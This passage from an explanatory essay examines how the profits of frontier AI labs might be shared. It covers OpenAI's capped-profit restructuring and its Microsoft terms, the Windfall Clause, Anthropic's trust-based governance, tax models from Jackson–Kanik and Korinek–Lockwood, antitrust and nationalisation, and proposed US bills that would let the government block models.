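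Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, which gave it a way to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over the years. Under the definition in a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate all the profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion in total.

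Under that test, OpenAI could have built AGI as its own charter defines it without ending Microsoft's rights. Price competition among several labs with equally good AI could have kept OpenAI's profit far below $100 billion, even if their models did most of the world's work.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. The Foundation still appoints every director and can replace any of them.

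Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money depends on how large OpenAI's profits turn out to be. If all the capped claims had totaled a hypothetical $500 billion and OpenAI had to pay them first, the nonprofit would have received nothing until profits passed that amount.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
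| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | $325 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares than under the profit cap only if the total is below about $676 billion. The middle row uses OpenAI's latest valuation, as reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The $30.9 trillion comes from a scenario in Mowshowitz's critique, which builds on Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share of the gains from AI. Mowshowitz warns against valuing the company on such a projection, but the cap existed mainly for such outcomes.

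The Foundation did keep some extra claim in case OpenAI is extremely successful. It holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6 per cent a year. The further the price exceeds the target, the more shares the Foundation gets, though OpenAI hasn't said how many. The warrant would add something in the last row of the table but nothing in the middle row. New share issues will reduce the Foundation's 26 per cent stake over time.

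At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These assets make it the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 per cent of its wealth. Nearly all of that wealth is in OpenAI, whose shares the public can't yet buy.

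### What critics and attorneys general said

Critics argued that no payment could make up for the change. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* says that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they believed the public would be harmed if a company with a profit motive developed AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that a successful OpenAI might capture almost unlimited value, which "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

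OpenAI says it needs ordinary shares to raise money and attract staff. This is partly convincing, because a claim on trillions of dollars is worthless if the lab can't pay for its next model. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by June 2026, and a separately negotiated cap for each investor would have been hard to list. But the need for ordinary shares doesn't settle whether 26 per cent and a warrant were a fair price for everything above the caps.

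The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required the deal to be financially fair to the nonprofit in return for the state not objecting, but most of its conditions concern control. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

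Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and critic of the restructuring, told 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the result was "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The nonprofit lost, among other things, exclusive control of any AGI that OpenAI develops, because Microsoft can sell it until 2032. Whitmer thought the arrangement could still work well, but that much would depend on the boards. The safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff to oversee one of the world's most valuable companies. If the committee used its power to stop a release, shareholders could lose billions.

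### How Microsoft's position changed

OpenAI (2025) set out new terms with Microsoft on the day of the restructuring, and OpenAI (2026) announced further changes in April.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | Capped | Ordinary shares, no cap | The same |
| Rights to models after AGI | None | Until 2032 | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No longer affects payments |
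| OpenAI's revenue payments | Continue | End once the panel confirms AGI | End in 2030, up to a fixed total |

In October, Microsoft gained uncapped shares, rights to AI more advanced than AGI, and permission to pursue AGI itself. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April, OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies.

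OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If this applied to all of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, Microsoft would get $2 billion for a quarter in which OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. A partner with a claim on revenue gets paid even while the lab loses money, whereas shareholders and charities have to wait for profits.

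### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a promise that any AI company could make. A company that signed would give away a rising share of its profits if they became very large compared with world output. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. In today's world economy of about $110 trillion, they would produce these payments:

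| Yearly profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| $500 billion | 0.45% | $3.9 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $230 billion | 10% |
| $11 trillion | 10% | $2.0 trillion | 18% |

Under the clause, a lab could become the most profitable company in history and still give away less than 1 per cent of its profits. The clause is meant for a world where one company's profits rival the output of large countries. OpenAI's cap could have taken effect much sooner, because it depended on how much each investor had put in.

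But the Windfall Clause preserves more of the incentive to earn profits than OpenAI's cap did. Once an investor reached OpenAI's cap, every further dollar went to the nonprofit, so the investor had no financial reason to want the company to earn more. Under the clause, the company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that a cap on dividends creates legal complications because it leaves some shareholders unable to receive anything more.

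American directors have to act in the company's interest, so a promise to give away profits needs a business justification. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs little when a company makes it, because the company will probably never have to pay. The company may get goodwill from employees and customers straight away, and governments may be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. The small payments at lower profits also have a legal purpose, because a company that has made them for years would find it hard to convince a court that it never meant to be bound.

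The argument that a promise to share windfall profits would cost a lab little gets weaker as the lab gets closer to dominance. If a lab has a one in a thousand chance of earning $2.2 trillion a year, the promise costs it $230 million a year on average. If the chance is one in ten, the average cost is $23 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking less of companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, but this would let the leading lab make the smallest promise.

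A lab could also avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate or by spending the money before it appears as profit in its accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent the first by counting the profits of the whole corporate group. Inflated research budgets would be hard to detect, because a lab in a close race might want to spend nearly everything on research anyway. A company that refuses to sign keeps all its money and could outspend one that has signed. Somebody also has to distribute the payments, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, without wasting them or favouring their own country.

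### Anthropic's structure gives control but no fixed share

Anthropic has never had a profit cap. It is a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't require them to put profit second, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to any money.

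Two special shares determine who does the balancing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four current trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. The seven founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. That share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

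Neither share carries any claim on profits. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would make the Trust a weaker check than its board seats suggest. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Charities could still receive a lot of money from Anthropic. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder holds about 240 million shares. At the listing price of $83, the fund is worth about $70 billion and the pledged shares about $112 billion. Together they are roughly 12 per cent of the company, a little under half the percentage OpenAI's Foundation received. The pledges take nothing from other shareholders.

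Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could make some investors value the company less. Any discount was too small to stop the largest listing on record. Investors may think the directors will rarely have to choose between safety and profit, or that they will choose profit when they do.

### Taxing competitive labs and a monopoly

Voluntary promises may matter less than taxes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that sharing the gains will involve taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies", and OpenAI has proposed relying more on taxes on capital gains and company profits.

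How much a government could collect from the labs depends on competition. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), the economists Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik model an economy with three kinds of worker: those AI can replace, such as translators; those who build AI but could also work elsewhere, such as machine-learning engineers; and others, such as nurses, who become more productive with AI. In their model, if labs compete, the price of AI falls to the cost of making it, so the labs have no profits to tax.

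The money instead goes to the people who build AI. The version below has equal numbers of each kind of worker and gives every input equal weight in the model's formulas. Wages start at 100, and AI productivity is 1 when companies first find AI worth using.

| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' wage | AI builders' wage | Other workers' wage | Tax on builders that restores replaceable workers to 100 | Tax on builders that shares the gains equally |
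|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 146 | 105 | 24% | 28% |
| 1.73 | 55 | 165 | 110 | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 78 | 235 | 157 | 9% | 33% |

The tax needed to protect replaceable workers from losses rises at first, then falls once AI has made the whole economy rich enough to compensate them easily. Sharing the gains equally takes a higher tax, which doesn't fall again. At a productivity of 1.5, the tax that only prevents losses still leaves the builders with 111, so every group is at least as well off as before AI.

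A monopolist charges more for AI, which slows AI's spread. Replaceable workers lose less at first, but the economy also produces less. Jackson and Kanik find that a government could cap the monopolist's price at the competitive level or take all its profits, and then compensate workers as in the competitive case. If the government can take only part of the profits, it also has to tax the builders until the monopolist's profits have grown large enough to cover the replaceable workers' losses.

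Taking all the profits works in this model because AI improves without anyone having to pay for research. A real lab that expected to lose all its profits would have no reason to train another model. The lab in the opening example spends $10 billion on training and has $12 billion left after paying for computing, so its profit is $2 billion. Its investors need $1 billion of that. A 60 per cent tax on the profit would leave $800 million, so investors would put their money elsewhere.

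A government can avoid this by sharing the costs as well as the profits. Suppose it pays 60 per cent of the training bill and takes 60 per cent of the $12 billion. The lab then invests $4 billion and gets back $4.8 billion, the same 20 per cent return as without the tax, and the government makes $1.2 billion. Norway similarly taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent but lets them deduct most of their investment straight away, and they have kept drilling. But a lab, unlike an oil field, might move abroad.

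In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that if AI replaces most human work and wages stop being a good source of tax revenue, governments could rely mainly on taxing what people buy. That tax would also fail if AI systems eventually used most of the economy's output to build more AI, because people would buy only a small part of that output. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a renewable resource.

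Suppose AI systems worth $1 trillion grow by 20 per cent a year. A government that takes 10 per cent of their value each year collects $100 billion at first, and one that takes 5 per cent collects $50 billion. But the untaxed part keeps growing, so after 20 years the lower tax brings in about $820 billion a year and the higher one about $670 billion. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value revenue now compared with revenue later. A profit tax on today's labs involves a similar trade-off, because labs can't spend the money the government takes on better models.

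### Break-ups, price limits and public ownership

Antitrust action usually reduces a company's profits instead of passing them to the government. In 1956, the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free, and a later case led to its break-up in 1984. A court could similarly make a dominant lab license its models or methods. Rivals would catch up and the lab's price ceiling would fall, as it would under most of Korinek and Vipra's remedies. Customers would gain, but the government would have less profit to tax.

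Price regulation would also leave the money with customers, but the lab would keep its monopoly. Investors have put about $233 billion into Anthropic, including the proceeds of its listing. If a regulator allowed Anthropic the 9.84 per cent return that American electric utilities get on average, it could earn about $23 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $120 billion needed to justify its market value. Regulators would struggle to set the price because AI models change within months, unlike power stations, which last for decades.

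Public ownership changes who gets the profits without reducing them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national investment fund that would receive half the shares of the largest AI companies, according to Axios. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, half of it is worth $750 billion. The company could charge the same prices and make the same models, but its other shareholders would get only half as much. The government might then become less willing to break up a monopoly because it would share in the profits.

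Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on data centres instead. While computing is scarce, data centre owners would probably bear most of the tax, because they already charge as much as the labs will pay. Once computing is plentiful, they would pass more of the tax on to the labs. Unlike a share of profits, the tax would be due even if a lab was losing money.

Governments have also bought whole companies. Saudi Arabia took over the oil company Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020, Aramco was the only company profitable enough to owe anything under their schedule. A company can therefore remain very profitable after nationalisation, with most of the money going to the state. The American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes property. If it bought a lab at its market price, it would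 be paying shareholders for the profits they expect, so it would gain only if the lab earned more than they expected.

### Bills that would let the government block models

A government can also reduce a lab's profits through regulation, without claiming a share of them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block models it judged dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others and would allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

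The effect on a leading lab would depend on whose models the government blocked. In the earlier example, one lab's agent does work worth $100,000, and the rival's does work worth $90,000 and costs $5,000, so the first lab can charge up to $15,000. If the government blocked the first lab's agent and left it with an older one worth $92,000, it could charge at most $7,000. If the government blocked the rival's agent instead, and the next best agent also cost $5,000 but did work worth only $50,000, the first lab could charge up to $55,000. A law that mainly blocked open-weight models, or models from weaker labs with poor safeguards, could therefore make the leading lab much more profitable.
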